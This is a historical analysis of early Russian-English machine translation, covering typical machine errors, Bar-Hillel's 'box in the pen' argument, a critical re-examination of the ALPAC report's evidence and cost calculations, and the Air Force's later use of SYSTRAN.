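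| serotonin | gray-fineness | SEROTONINA | serotonin |
| the doses of radiation that astronauts received | Obtained by astronauts of dose of radiation | Obtained by KOSMONAVTAMI of dose of radiation | Received/obtained by astronauts of the dosage of the radiation |

The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" also mean "cage" and "fabric", but a dictionary restricted to biology would have given the right meanings for a biology article. The Mark II seems to have translated "serotonin" as "gray-fineness" because it took the longest match in its dictionary. If the dictionary had no entry for serotonin, the longest pieces it could find were apparently *sero-*, "gray", and *tonina*, "fineness". The same program split the name of a scientist, Antipov, into "Anti-Pov".

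Bunker-Ramo's program printed more alternatives, so its output included the right word more often. But its version of the first phrase in the table allowed eighteen readings, and the reader had to choose among them without seeing the Russian. Later in the article, the program printed "there is/there are/is/eat basis to hope", because one Russian form can mean "is" or "to eat".

Word order was harder, as the phrase about doses shows. Russian marks a noun's role mainly by its ending, so writers can move words around freely, whereas English relies on position. The Russian *dozy* can mean "of a dose" or "doses". All three programs rendered it with "of", which left the sentence with no subject. A Russian reader can tell from the plural verb further on that "doses" is the subject. To do the same, a program had to analyse the whole sentence before printing the first word, and get the analysis right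 even when many other words were ambiguous too. Georgetown's program looked for subjects and predicates but still failed to identify the subject here.

### What the editors corrected

Two studies counted the corrections that post-editors made to machine translations from Russian, and ALPAC's report reprints both. IBM's study covered four articles of 1,200 to 1,700 words each, in which the editors made between 14 and 36 corrections per hundred words. In three of the articles, about half the corrections dealt with words that had several meanings and about a tenth with word order. The fourth had far more miscellaneous corrections than the other three combined, and IBM had counted every digit and symbol in its formulas as a word, so its results reflect the handling of mathematics more than the translation of Russian.

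The consultants Arthur D. Little classified 7,573 corrections to about 200 pages from the Foreign Technology Division:

| Correction | Share |
|---|---|
| Insert a missing "a" or "the" | 19% |
| Insert another missing word | 16% |
| Replace a wrong word | 26% |
| Change the word order | 13% |
| Settle a choice between two printed alternatives | 12% |
| Other, including Russian words and symbols | 15% |

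When the machine printed two alternatives separated by a slash, both were wrong about three times in ten, so the pairs were a less reliable guide to the meaning than they appeared.

These counts give every correction the same weight. Russian has no articles, so the machine had to supply "the" itself, and it often failed. A missing "the" rarely misleads a scientist, but translating the Russian word for "cell" as "cage" might. One misplaced phrase can ruin a sentence and still count as a single correction, so the modest share for word order probably understates the trouble it caused.

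### The spirit and the flesh

Hutchins (1995), in *"The whisky was invisible", or Persistent myths of MT*, looked for the source of the best-known story about early machine translation and found no system that had produced it. In the story, a computer translates "The spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into Russian and back, and produces "The vodka is good but the meat is rotten". At a London discussion in April 1956, E. H. Ullrich complained about the poor translations he had read in the Paris press before the war, and joked that newspapers might enjoy machine-made versions such as "the ghost wills but the meat is feeble". A British linguists' journal printed the full story in February 1958, with whisky instead of vodka, under the heading "Apocryphal". *Harper's Magazine* told it as fact in August 1962. The writer got it from an architect, who credited Eisenhower's interpreter.

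No source supports the claim that a real machine produced the translation in the story. The supposed test began with a translation into Russian, which the builders of American programs were not attempting at the time, since their programs translated out of Russian. The "maritime piglets" example, however, is real machine output.

### The box in the pen

Grammar rules and specialised dictionaries could have fixed many of these errors, but Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, argued that some would remain whatever the programmers did. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a story about a small boy, John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where children play. Any English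 speaker knows at once that the box was in the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to determine this.

Bar-Hillel was arguing against Weaver's idea of settling a word's meaning from the words on either side. He replied that this works for intelligent readers because they already know how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, which the story doesn't tell them. Looking for related words nearby does not help either. A program might use "inkstand" to correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

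Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could simply give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". People also know far more than anyone could write down, because they infer new facts whenever they need them. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. He granted that a machine might one day make such inferences, but said nobody had seriously proposed how.

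Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how many ambiguities a program had removed. If the words in a twenty-word sentence have two meanings on average, the sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations. A program that leaves only four words ambiguous, with three meanings each, reduces these to 81 and seems almost finished. But the remaining words are the hardest, and Bar-Hillel expected resolving them to take many times the effort already spent.

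His practical conclusion was milder than his title. He accepted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare in scientific writing, and that whole articles might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a service that promised the quality of a good human translator would need a post-editor. Once sponsors accepted that, they could stop waiting for a perfect machine and start using partly automatic ones, whose principles were already well understood. He thought the field's promises had delayed that change.

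In his preface to Georgetown's 1963 report, Dostert dismissed "contrived puzzlers", without naming Bar-Hillel, and wrote that results had overtaken the debate about whether machine translation was possible. He had a point about priorities, since his team's output had many errors far simpler than the one in Bar-Hillel's pen example. But he did not answer Bar-Hillel's argument, which was about the errors that would remain after the team had fixed the simpler ones. Victor Yngve of MIT, who did not give up on the goal, wrote in 1964 that the work had hit a "semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would have to wait until machines could understand the text.

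Bar-Hillel was right that translating the sentence about the pen requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Today's language models, which learn by predicting words across enormous amounts of text, translate the sentence correctly. The example is so famous that it may have appeared many times in their training text, along with the explanation, but the models also translate newly invented sentences of the same kind, which is better evidence. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia, because enough of it was implicit in what people had already written. Bar-Hillel did not consider that possibility. It makes Weaver's hope for statistics look better, though Weaver imagined nothing on this scale.

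Bar-Hillel's argument for human checking has held up better. He pointed out that a specialised dictionary is dangerous because it is nearly always right. When a chemical term is used in another sense, the machine prints a plausible but false sentence, which a post-editor may have no reason to suspect. Systems that learn from text produce far smoother English than the Mark II did, but they still make mistakes, and the smooth English can hide them.

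### Readers who wanted it anyway

Scientists at Ispra and Oak Ridge used the Georgetown system's raw output for years. Bozena Henisz-Dostert questioned these readers and found them largely satisfied with the service. Bowker, a translation researcher who later surveyed the literature, counted her study among the few detailed reports on what recipients thought of machine translation, although it was somewhat dated by then.

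Henisz-Dostert's user survey is weak evidence of the translations' accuracy. She had worked on the Georgetown system, so she was evaluating her own team's product. A survey of users also tends to miss the scientists who tried the output once and gave up. Most importantly, a reader who knows no Russian can report that a translation was useful but cannot tell whether a plausible sentence was wrong.

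The scientists' satisfaction was probably real, even though readers in controlled tests understood raw output less well than human translation. The scientists at the two laboratories chose papers in their own fields. A biologist who reads about "cages of different fabrics in culture" will soon think of cells and tissues, and can get much of the rest from the equations, tables and graphs. Regular users also got used to the style of the output. The physicist Robert Beyer tried post-editing and found it as slow as translating from scratch. He compared the output to pidgin English and said that learning Russian would not be much harder than learning to read it. He meant this as a criticism, but it mattered less to people who had already learned to read the output.

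The tests compared raw output with a finished human translation of the same text, but a scientist deciding whether a Russian paper was worth pursuing was often choosing between raw output now, a human translation later and nothing at all. A rough idea of the subject and method was enough for that decision, and a mistake usually led to nothing worse than an unnecessary request for a proper translation or a useful paper missed. Shiner had expected engineers to use the Air Force machine's rough English in the same way. The risk was greater for an intelligence analyst who worked outside the paper's field and took a single figure or claim from it, because that analyst didn't know enough Russian or biology to notice that "cage" should have been "cell".

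## What did the ALPAC report find, and did its evidence support it?

In October 1963 Leland Haworth, director of the National Science Foundation, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent committee on machine translation. He was acting for the Foundation, the CIA and the Defense Department, which had formed a joint group to coordinate their spending and wanted technical advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 and submitted its report in August 1965. The Academy published it in November 1966.

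ALPAC found that the government had more translators than it needed, that the Air Force was paying too much for slow and mediocre translations, and that nobody could foresee useful machine translation. Its case against the Air Force service was strong, though some of the arithmetic was wrong. It had much less evidence about the needs of intelligence agencies, the value of raw output, and the future of the technology.

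### The committee and its question

John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist, ran its main experiment. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard and David Hays of the RAND Corporation had both researched machine translation but, according to Hutchins, had become disillusioned with its progress. Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on artificial intelligence, and Eric Hamp of the University of Chicago was a linguist. Another linguist, Charles Hockett of Cornell, resigned before the others wrote the report.

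The committee heard from translators, translation agencies and the companies building the machines. It also heard from the director of the Joint Publications Research Service, which supplied the government with human translations by part-time contractors and became ALPAC's preferred alternative to machine translation. The witness list includes nobody from the Foreign Technology Division, whose service ALPAC criticised most, although Gilbert King, who had designed the division's machine, appeared. The committee relied on a study by Arthur D. Little for figures on the division.

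ALPAC accepted two reasons for spending public money on the field. An agency could support good science that was broadly relevant to its mission, or pay for work that clearly promised early savings, better performance or an answer to an operational need. The committee concluded that the agencies had mostly been paying for practical results, so it examined the government's whole supply of translations and asked whether machines could improve it.

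The National Academy of Sciences' ALPAC report also defined machine translation narrowly, as producing useful text without human translation or editing. It could therefore state that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text", even though the Air Force was putting 100,000 words a day through its machine. ALPAC did not count that output because editors corrected it. The statement was partly a matter of definition, and it depended heavily on what counted as "useful".

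### Was there a shortage of translators?

The Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It could have doubled its output at once with slightly more office staff. The Washington office of the US Employment Service had 523 translators registered and no open request for a full-time one. Some translators would work for $6 or less per 1,000 words.

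ALPAC also followed up with 45 information offices, most of them in government, that had told Congress a lack of translators was limiting their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine clearly confirmed the problem. Seven of these said they lacked authorised posts, and only one said it could not find qualified people. ALPAC concluded that the problem was one for budget officials and did not justify funding research on machine translation.

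That was a fair reading of the labour market, but an office can also lack translations because it has no money for a translator, and a cheap enough machine might have helped it. One programme gave agencies free translations, which were done abroad and paid for with foreign currency from sales of American farm surpluses. Agencies asked for five times as much as it could supply, but ALPAC replied that people always want more of something free. The same reply applies to the 1960 projection that critical needs required fifty times as many translators, which counted material that nobody had offered to pay for.

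ALPAC suspected that the government was translating too much. In a 1962 study, referees for American journals read papers from translated Soviet journals and would have accepted 76 percent of the cancer papers, but only 31 percent of those in physiology and 23 percent of those in biophysics. The committee wanted agencies to translate what someone had asked for, and to do it quickly.

ALPAC's evidence on intelligence was thinner. It called it "decisive" that no intelligence organisation it met was demanding more money for human translation, and it had heard that analysts had no time to read more. But an appendix on job vacancies in Washington lists one agency, NSA, that had asked for permanent full-time translators. The thousands of contractors were of little use to NSA, because they worked at home and could hardly take intercepts there. ALPAC had shown a surplus of people to translate open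 Soviet literature, but it had presented almost no evidence about the supply of linguists with security clearances.

### The Air Force service and its rivals

ALPAC's strongest evidence was about cost and delay at the Foreign Technology Division. The table puts all the prices on the same basis, using the committee's estimate that 1,000 Russian words translate into 1,350 English words.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time to deliver |
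|---|---|---|
| Division's machine, with post-editing | $36, without overhead or equipment | 109 days on average, 44 for urgent documents |
| Division's own translators | $40, without overhead | Not stated |
| Division's contractors | $33, with the contractors' overhead | Usually 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60, with overhead | 50 pages in 15 days, 100 pages in 30 |

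The machine could translate an average document of about 8,000 Russian words in little more than an hour. Nearly all of the 109 days therefore passed while documents waited in a queue at each stage, editors corrected the English, and other staff retyped it and put the figures and equations back in. A contractor would have delivered the same document in about 75 days. The comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service is less exact, because ALPAC compared the division's measured times with the service's stated policy.

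The committee was "at a loss to understand" why the division did not use the service, which it said could do the work faster and for less than half the price. ALPAC's own figures do not support the claim about price. The service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the machine cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words. On the same basis, the service cost 60 percent as much as the machine. But the $36 left out overhead and equipment. If those added more than about $7 per 1,000 Russian words, the service did cost less than half as much.

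The breakdown of the $36 supports a better argument than the one ALPAC used. Post-editing accounted for 31 percent of the cost, retyping and layout for 40 percent, and typing the Russian into the machine for 11 percent. If the machine's English had needed no correction, the division would have saved about $11 but still spent about $25 per 1,000 words, more than the service charged for a finished human translation. Research on better grammar rules could not have closed that gap without changes in the rest of the office.

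ALPAC had only weak evidence that the service's translations were also better. Six science editors and the owner of a translation agency ranked ten documents, five from each source, by how well they read. The service's documents ranked higher, but Carroll calculated that a gap this large could easily have arisen by chance. One of the division's five was an unedited human draft, which nearly every judge ranked last. Without it, the division's average score rises from 300 to 355 out of 700, against 470 for the service. The documents were also on different subjects, and the judges did not compare them with the Russian, so a dull original or a mistranslation that read well could have affected the ranking.

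A separate experiment tested whether post-editing saved translators' time. Twenty-three translators each translated one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But the four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when post-editing, and the four slowest produced 37 percent more. Eight people found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six about the same. ALPAC's main text reported that post-editing took as long as translation and quoted at length a physicist who disliked it. Hutchins objects that this stressed the negative side of an inconclusive study. The results suggest that an agency could have saved time by giving machine output to its slower translators, though it would then have depended on its weaker staff to catch the machine's errors.

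### How well could people read raw output?

*An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966) compared six English versions of 144 Russian sentences from a cybernetics book, three by people and three by machines. Half of the 36 raters were Harvard science students who knew no Russian, and the other half read Russian well. Each rater saw every sentence in only one version, on its own and in random order, and scored its clarity from 1 to 9. The rater then saw the original, or a careful translation of it, and scored how much it added to what the first version had conveyed. If it added a lot, the first version was unfaithful.

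The students gave the human translations average clarity scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea only after considerable study. One sentence was about what degree of automation entitles us to call a mechanism an automaton. The weakest program translated the end of it as "the law/right to call the given mechanism by the automatic/slot mach. machine".

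Scores for clarity and faithfulness went together on average, but not in every sentence, and human translators could also mislead readers with a smooth sentence. Another Russian sentence meant that by no means every machine is an automaton. The "careful" published human translation read "However, each machine is far from being called an automaton". The students found this very clear, at 8.33, until they saw how much the correct version changed it. A program's clumsier "by far not every machine is called automatic machine" scored lower for clarity but was much closer to the meaning.

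Carroll's experiment showed convincingly that the human translations were better than the machine ones, but it was weak evidence of how much longer people would take to read unedited machine translations. The raters took about twice as long over the machine sentences, but they timed themselves, and their times included deciding on a score as well as reading. They also saw each sentence without its surrounding text.

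Pfafflin (1965), in *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, had already measured the effect of such conditions at Bell Laboratories, where Pierce worked. Engineers there called 68 percent of machine-translated sentences clear when they read them in their original paragraphs. The figure fell to 49 percent when the sentences appeared alone on cards, and to 39 percent when human translations were mixed in. Carroll had good reasons for using both isolated sentences and a mixture, since he wanted independent judgements across the whole range of quality, but machine output looked worst under these conditions.

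Pfafflin also tested comprehension. Sixty-four engineers read passages from a Soviet telecommunications journal and answered 41 questions from memory. Their average scores were 32.7 for human translations and 28.4 for machine translations. People who had not read the passages averaged 14.6, so readers of the machine output had learned about a quarter less. When another group could look back at the text, the scores were 34.1 and 32.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. Machine-translated passages took an average of 4.6 minutes to read, compared with 3.7 for human translations, but the gap had nearly disappeared by the fourth passage. Eighty-six percent of readers called the machine output adequate for deciding whether to request a better translation. Before the test, someone had corrected misprints in the machine output and replaced the few untranslated words.

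ALPAC's report mentions Pfafflin's work only among earlier methods that Carroll considered unsatisfactory. Carroll objected that each translation would need a new comprehension test, and that these tests would vary in difficulty. This variation matters for a standard scale of quality, but much less for testing whether an engineer can use a translation.

The committee gave more attention to a larger test of the Air Force machine's output. In that test, 384 graduate students in physics, earth sciences and electrical engineering read whole articles and answered multiple-choice questions (Orr and Small, 1967, *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents*). Each student read a third of the material in human translation, a third as post-edited machine output and a third as raw machine output. The table gives the averages for physics.

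| Physics students | Human translation | Post-edited | Raw output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 83.6% | 81.0% | 75.6% |
| Minutes for a third of the material | 87 | 98 | 110 |
| Correct answers per ten minutes | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

ALPAC reported that physics readers of raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower, with a comprehension level 29 percent lower. The last figure is the fall in correct answers per ten minutes, so it combines the losses of accuracy and speed and does not show a further loss of understanding. For earth sciences, ALPAC gave this fall as 25 percent, but Orr and Small's published data give 32 percent, so ALPAC's figures did not always exaggerate the machine's faults.

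Orr and Small called the raw output "surprisingly good" and suggested that training readers might be cheaper than paying editors. They also found many mistakes in the typed Russian, including more than 400 misspellings in the electrical engineering articles, which the machine could not be expected to translate. Still, the physics students got 24 percent of the questions wrong with raw output and 16 percent with human translation, a large difference for anyone relying on a particular fact.

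### Seventeen readers

Raw output was cheap to produce, so ALPAC asked whether the saving would survive the extra time it took to read. The committee used this formula:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

S is the saving per 1,000 Russian words. CH is the cost of human translation and CM is the cost of raw machine output. W is the reader's hourly pay, including benefits, and N is the number of readers. TM and TH are the hours a person needs to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation, respectively.

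ALPAC put the cost of human translation at $21.60, raw machine output at $7.63 and the reader's time at $10 an hour. It assumed that a human translation took 0.08 hours to read, based on a speed of 200 words a minute, and doubled this to 0.16 hours for raw output based on Carroll's experiment. Raw output therefore saved $13.97 in translation, but the extra reading time cost 80 cents per reader. The break-even point was about 17.5 readers, above which human translation was cheaper.

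Two of these inputs contain small mistakes. ALPAC derived the $10 from a salary of $12,000 over 220 days, which it gave as $60 a day. The correct figure is $54.55, and using it raises the break-even point to 19. The reading speed was for English words, while the costs were for Russian ones. Adjusting for that alone lowers the break-even point to 13. Correcting both mistakes gives 14.

The doubled reading time matters far more. If "21 percent slower" means raw output takes 21 percent more time to read, break-even rises to 83 readers. If it means people read at 79 percent of normal speed, break-even is 66. Orr and Small's data show that the second meaning is right, and their exact figure of 27.3 percent more time gives 64.

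That is not necessarily the best estimate, because the students also made more mistakes and read much more slowly than 200 words a minute. The next table varies only the extra reading time and keeps ALPAC's other inputs.

| Assumption about raw output | Extra minutes per reader, per 1,000 words | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes twice as long (ALPAC, from Carroll's ratings) | 4.8 | 17 to 18 |
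| Takes 27% longer, from a normal speed of 200 words a minute | 1.3 | 64 |
| Takes 41% longer for each correct answer, from the same speed | 2.0 | 43 |
| Takes as many extra minutes as in the physics test | about 3.5 | about 24 |

The last row includes time answering questions, so it describes someone studying an article closely. Adjusting for the difference between Russian and English words would lower all these figures by about a quarter. ALPAC's answer was therefore reasonable for close study but much too low for ordinary reading. The committee had both Carroll's results and the early results of the reading test, but used only Carroll's doubled time in the formula.

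The number of readers was even less certain. One agency had told ALPAC that it normally made 175 copies of a translation from the open literature, and that such documents were about 90 percent of its total. On the next page, the report treats the 175 copies as 175 readers. Some copies may have had several readers and others none. ALPAC had reason to suspect that some went unread, because it recommended research into translations that nobody read. With a break-even point of 64 readers, raw output would still have lost money if more than about 37 percent of the copies had each been read in full by one person. People who only glanced at a page would have added almost nothing to the cost.

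ALPAC applied the result to a hypothetical agency that used 11 million Russian words a year, and calculated a loss of $1,257,597 from giving raw output to 175 readers per document. With Orr and Small's 27 percent, the loss falls to about $240,000. But ALPAC had reached the 11 million by assuming that 50 analysts each read 1,000 words a day for 220 days. The agency would need that many words only if no two analysts read the same document. Each translation would then have one reader rather than 175, and under ALPAC's formula raw output would save about $145,000 a year.

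The formula also left out several costs that would have counted against the machine, including the cost of mistakes. The $7.63 apparently excluded overhead and the purchase of equipment, as the division's $36 did, whereas the $21.60 included overhead. ALPAC acknowledged that the fair comparison for rough machine output was a rough human translation, dictated and left uncorrected, but it had no price for one. Professional interpreters had dictated translations of United Nations minutes in about a quarter of the time that full translation took, with little loss of quality. In Carroll's experiment, one of the quick human versions scored 8.21, almost the same as the careful one. If agencies could get something that good for much less than $21.60, raw machine output would have struggled to compete, however many people read it. But neither the formula nor anything else in the report established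 this.

ALPAC also had some direct evidence from users in an intelligence organisation. It quoted Arthur D. Little's finding that the division's readers had generally considered unedited output unsatisfactory and had changed their attitude once editors corrected it. But ALPAC knew of only two attempts to give analysts raw output, both unsatisfactory, and did not discuss the scientists at Oak Ridge and Ispra who were using Georgetown's system. It printed a sample from Ispra but did not ask why people there were reading it.

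### What ALPAC recommended

The committee wanted the government to fund computational linguistics (the use of computers to study language) and practical improvements in translation. It thought agencies should support computational linguistics as science, without expecting better translations soon. For practical improvements, it listed nine subjects, including ways to measure quality, the causes of delay, faster methods for human translators, better reference works and the comparative cost of machine aids.

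ALPAC particularly liked a system at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. A translator underlined the difficult technical terms in a document, and a computer printed a glossary of them in the order they appeared. In a trial with only four people, translators took 66 percent longer on average without such a glossary and made a third fewer errors with one. The committee rated the quality of this kind of translation "excellent" and assumed that it would halve translators' time, although the trial result amounts to a saving of 40 percent. ALPAC demanded less evidence for the approach it favoured. But using the 40 percent figure would have raised its cost estimate only from about $315,000 to $340,000 a year, still below the $398,000 for post-edited machine translation.

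The published report opens with a letter in which Pierce estimated the cost of supporting computational linguistics. The Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy had reviewed the report in March 1966 and feared that agencies might read it as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics as well as machine translation. It asked Pierce for a statement of what the field needed. He proposed four or five centres at $600,000 to $700,000 a year each and put the annual total at $2.5 million to $3 million, more than the government had been spending in an average year on machine translation and related work. Pierce said the centres had to be large because small experiments and miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past".

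ALPAC was therefore proposing to redirect money. It also credited machine translation with helping to change the whole study of grammar, because programs that tried to analyse ordinary sentences had found far more possible structures in them than linguists had believed were there. Hutchins remarks that many people would now dispute how large a part machine translation played.

### Hutchins's objections

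Hutchins's main complaint about ALPAC's method concerns the four machine translations of the space biology article. ALPAC followed them with sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration and invited readers to notice that the older sentences were easier to read. It did not mention that two of the four programs were still experimental. None of the four had been prepared for the article, whereas the 1954 program had been prepared for its sentences. Readers who saw only these samples might conclude that ten years of research had made machine translation worse.

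ALPAC can answer much of this criticism. It described the 1954 sentences as simple or selected text and called such results "deceptively encouraging". Its point was that sponsors should never have judged the field by them, and Hutchins's reconstruction of the demonstration supports that. Leaving out the prototypes would not have helped the case for machine translation, since the two systems in service made plenty of mistakes in the same article. But the committee should have told readers which programs were in service, because a prototype's faults show the state of research rather than what an agency is getting for its money.

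Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only the translation needs of American scientists and government agencies, and almost entirely from Russian. English was already the main language of science. In a survey of *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent of the papers were in English and 14 percent in Russian, so American scientists needed translation less than scientists in most other countries. ALPAC paid little attention to companies selling abroad or to governments that had to publish in several languages.

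The best defence of the report is that three American agencies had asked what to do with their own budgets. They had spent most of their money on translating Russian, and ALPAC had no duty to find customers for the technology elsewhere. Hutchins grants that the committee was right to be sceptical, that the translations were poor for the money spent, and that translators' aids and basic research deserved support. His criticism applies more strongly to later readers who took a judgement about American purchases of Russian translation as proof that machine translation had failed everywhere.

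### The verdict and the forecast

ALPAC based its judgement of the systems of 1965 on prices, delivery times and tests with human readers. It had much less evidence for its forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The committee had scores for several programs at roughly one moment and no measure of how fast they were improving. Two of its industry witnesses, J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo, would not have advised their companies to open a translation service. King's company planned to open one, but with post-editors.

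The forecast also came before some of the evidence. Pierce's draft of 4 May 1965, ALPAC's *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, already contained the forecast almost word for word. The preliminary report on the reading test that ALPAC cited is dated 30 June, and the draft's list of appendices includes none on cost. The draft also put the Air Force's average delay at about 180 days, which the published report reduced to 109 without softening its criticism. Pierce did have Carroll's experiment, the figures on human translators and the comparison with the Joint Publications Research Service, but the committee could not have based its forecast on its later calculations about raw output.

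ALPAC hedged the forecast more than its reputation suggests. It called the sudden arrival of machine translation very unlikely but admitted that nobody could rule it out. It also quoted a letter from Victor Yngve of MIT, who agreed that raw output was of no practical use but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the necessary knowledge. "No predictable prospect" is a fair summary of that position, because no one could describe the steps that would lead to success. ALPAC described the field's original goal as producing English that readers could not tell from an American scientist's own writing. By that standard, "no immediate prospect" was a safe statement about general scientific text.

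Most of Pfafflin's engineers had already found raw output good enough for triage, but ALPAC never tested it for that purpose. Later researchers could at least have used Carroll's scale to check the forecast, by rating each new program against the same human translations. The scale's one set of scores, from 1965, covered three programs and a single book.

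## What became of government machine translation after ALPAC?

ALPAC's 1966 report cost American universities much of their federal money for machine translation, but the Air Force went on translating Russian by machine and soon had a better program for it. It is therefore an overstatement to say that ALPAC killed machine translation, as popular histories often do, or to blame it for the first "AI winter", a collapse in funding for artificial intelligence. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) points out that many accounts make the second claim.

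### Who stopped and who carried on

The National Science Foundation reacted most directly. *Mechanical Translation* (Roberts and Zarechnak, 1974) reports that the Foundation told all its machine translation grantees that it would not renew their awards. In 1964, the Foundation was supporting work at nine institutions, and the Defense Department had set aside nearly $2.5 million for the field. By autumn 1970, the entire federal government was funding five projects.

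The table combines their account with a list by Hutchins.

| Project | What became of it |
|---|---|
| University of Washington and University of Michigan | Both ended in 1962 |
| Georgetown | Had no funding after 1963 |
| Harvard | Ended in 1964 |
| IBM's group at Yorktown Heights | Ended in 1966 |
| Wayne State, from Russian | Had Navy money in 1970; ended in 1972 |
| University of Texas, from German | Had federal money in 1970; ended in 1975; revived in 1978 with money from Siemens |
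| Berkeley, from Chinese | Had federal money in 1970 |
| Logos, from English into Vietnamese | Had federal money in 1970 |
| Latsec, from Russian | Supplied the Air Force's working system in 1970 |

Four of these projects had lost their funding before ALPAC reported. Van Slype (1979), in *Evaluation of the 1978 Version of the SYSTRAN English-French Automatic System*, blamed the report for cutting off twenty to thirty American teams. That seems too many, since Roberts and Zarechnak count only 17 institutions with federal support between 1956 and 1965. They also describe officials who were already unhappy about the cost, the reliance on post-editing and the growing effort needed for each small advance. Some of the surviving projects would probably have closed anyway. But ALPAC gave sponsors a reason to stop funding them at the same time, and Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards interest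 in machine translation was "almost shameful".

American spending on machine translation stayed low for decades. Thomas Pedtke, a scientist at the Air Force's intelligence centre in Ohio, reported in *U.S. Government Support and Use of Machine Translation* (1997) that the United States had spent $20 million on research and development between 1978 and 1993, compared with about $70 million in Europe and $200 million in Japan. He was arguing for a bigger budget. American agencies had also spent about $20 million in the decade before ALPAC, when a dollar bought far more.

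The claim that ALPAC caused an AI winter is weaker. ALPAC judged only translation, and it recommended more funding for computational linguistics. Most of the general cuts to AI research came after 1973, when James Lighthill wrote a damning review for Britain's Science Research Council and the Pentagon's research agency began to insist on practical results.

### The Air Force changes machines

Peter Toma, who had programmed Georgetown's system, left in 1961 and began work on SYSTRAN a few years later. In *My First 30 Years with MT*, Toma (1997) recalled that he won a German research grant in 1965, sent a proposal to the Air Force's research centre at Rome, New York, at the end of that year, and then received money from the centre. The Air Force therefore seems to have been paying for a successor to the Mark II at about the time ALPAC published its report. Toma dates SYSTRAN's installation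 at the Foreign Technology Division to January 1969. In *Quality Control Procedures in Modification of the Air Force Russian-English MT System*, Dale Bostad (1982), who worked at the division, dates its operation to July 1970. The gap may be the time between delivery and full service.

The Mark II had worked almost word by word. It did not analyse sentences and never inserted "a" or "the". Toma (1976), in *An Operational Machine Translation System*, described how SYSTRAN went further:

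1. It looked up every word, taking idioms first, and attached codes for grammar and for broad meaning, such as "human" or "measurable".
2. It decided what part of speech each ambiguous word was.
3. It linked words that belonged together, such as a verb and its object.
4. It marked where each clause began and ended, then searched inside the clause for a subject and a predicate.
5. It chose English endings, prepositions and articles, and put the words into English order.

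The codes for meaning helped the program translate words such as *tsel'*, which can mean "target" or "purpose". The program checked the words connected to *tsel'* before choosing, since a projectile has a target and a phase of a mission has a purpose. In 1976 only a selected group of words had routines for making such choices.

Toma says SYSTRAN was ten times faster than the Mark II and translated "much better", but he was its inventor and gives no test results. Bostad offers better evidence of how the system developed, including a measure of progress that ALPAC had lacked. In 1978 the division began running new and old versions on the same Russian text and printing every sentence that differed. About seven in ten changes improved the translation and three in ten made it worse, because a new rule that repaired one construction could damage another. The division slowed down, tested each change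 on stored sentences and then on about 30,000 random ones, and accepted a new version only if it did little or no damage. After that, an update typically altered between 1 and 3 percent of sentences.

### Half the pages unedited

According to Slocum (1984), agencies kept using machine translation because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. Skipping editing and layout let the division avoid most of the delay that ALPAC had criticised, and by the mid-1970s it skipped both for about half its pages. A working group led by the US Air Force (1976) listed the division's output for a period ending in March 1976 and the direct cost of each product.

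| Product | Pages | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited machine translation | 20,991 | $8.63 |
| Partly edited machine translation | 14,143 | $17.87 |
| Fully edited machine translation | 951 | $32.38 |
| Human translation | 5,013 | $27.28 for a draft, $36.00 finished |

The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board found in 1975 that editing and layout made up three-quarters of the cost of a finished machine translation, slightly more than their share in ALPAC's breakdown ten years earlier. A better program had not made finished translations much cheaper. The division saved money by giving its analysts unfinished translations, which the board reported the analysts found "highly acceptable". In ALPAC's time, the division's readers had generally disliked unedited output. Better English probably changed some minds, but analysts may also have learned to read unedited translations, or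 preferred them to waiting for edited ones.

No other part of the Defense Department ran a large translation system. The Army's translators could handle more than twice as much Russian as the Army needed. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the CIA, produced 100 million words a year in sixty languages and said it had enough people. NSA wanted computer dictionaries and keyword searches, but insisted that a finished translation neither omit nor add anything significant. These answers support ALPAC's view that most agencies did not need machine translation. But the working group estimated that between 5 and 12 million words of useful Soviet material went untranslated every year. Most of it was in military journals and newspapers, whose looser prose the system handled badly.

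The group also considered using machines to decide which documents to send to a translator, but concluded that people should keep making that choice. Someone still had to type the Russian text into the computer, and a translator could skim a document in less time than the typing took.

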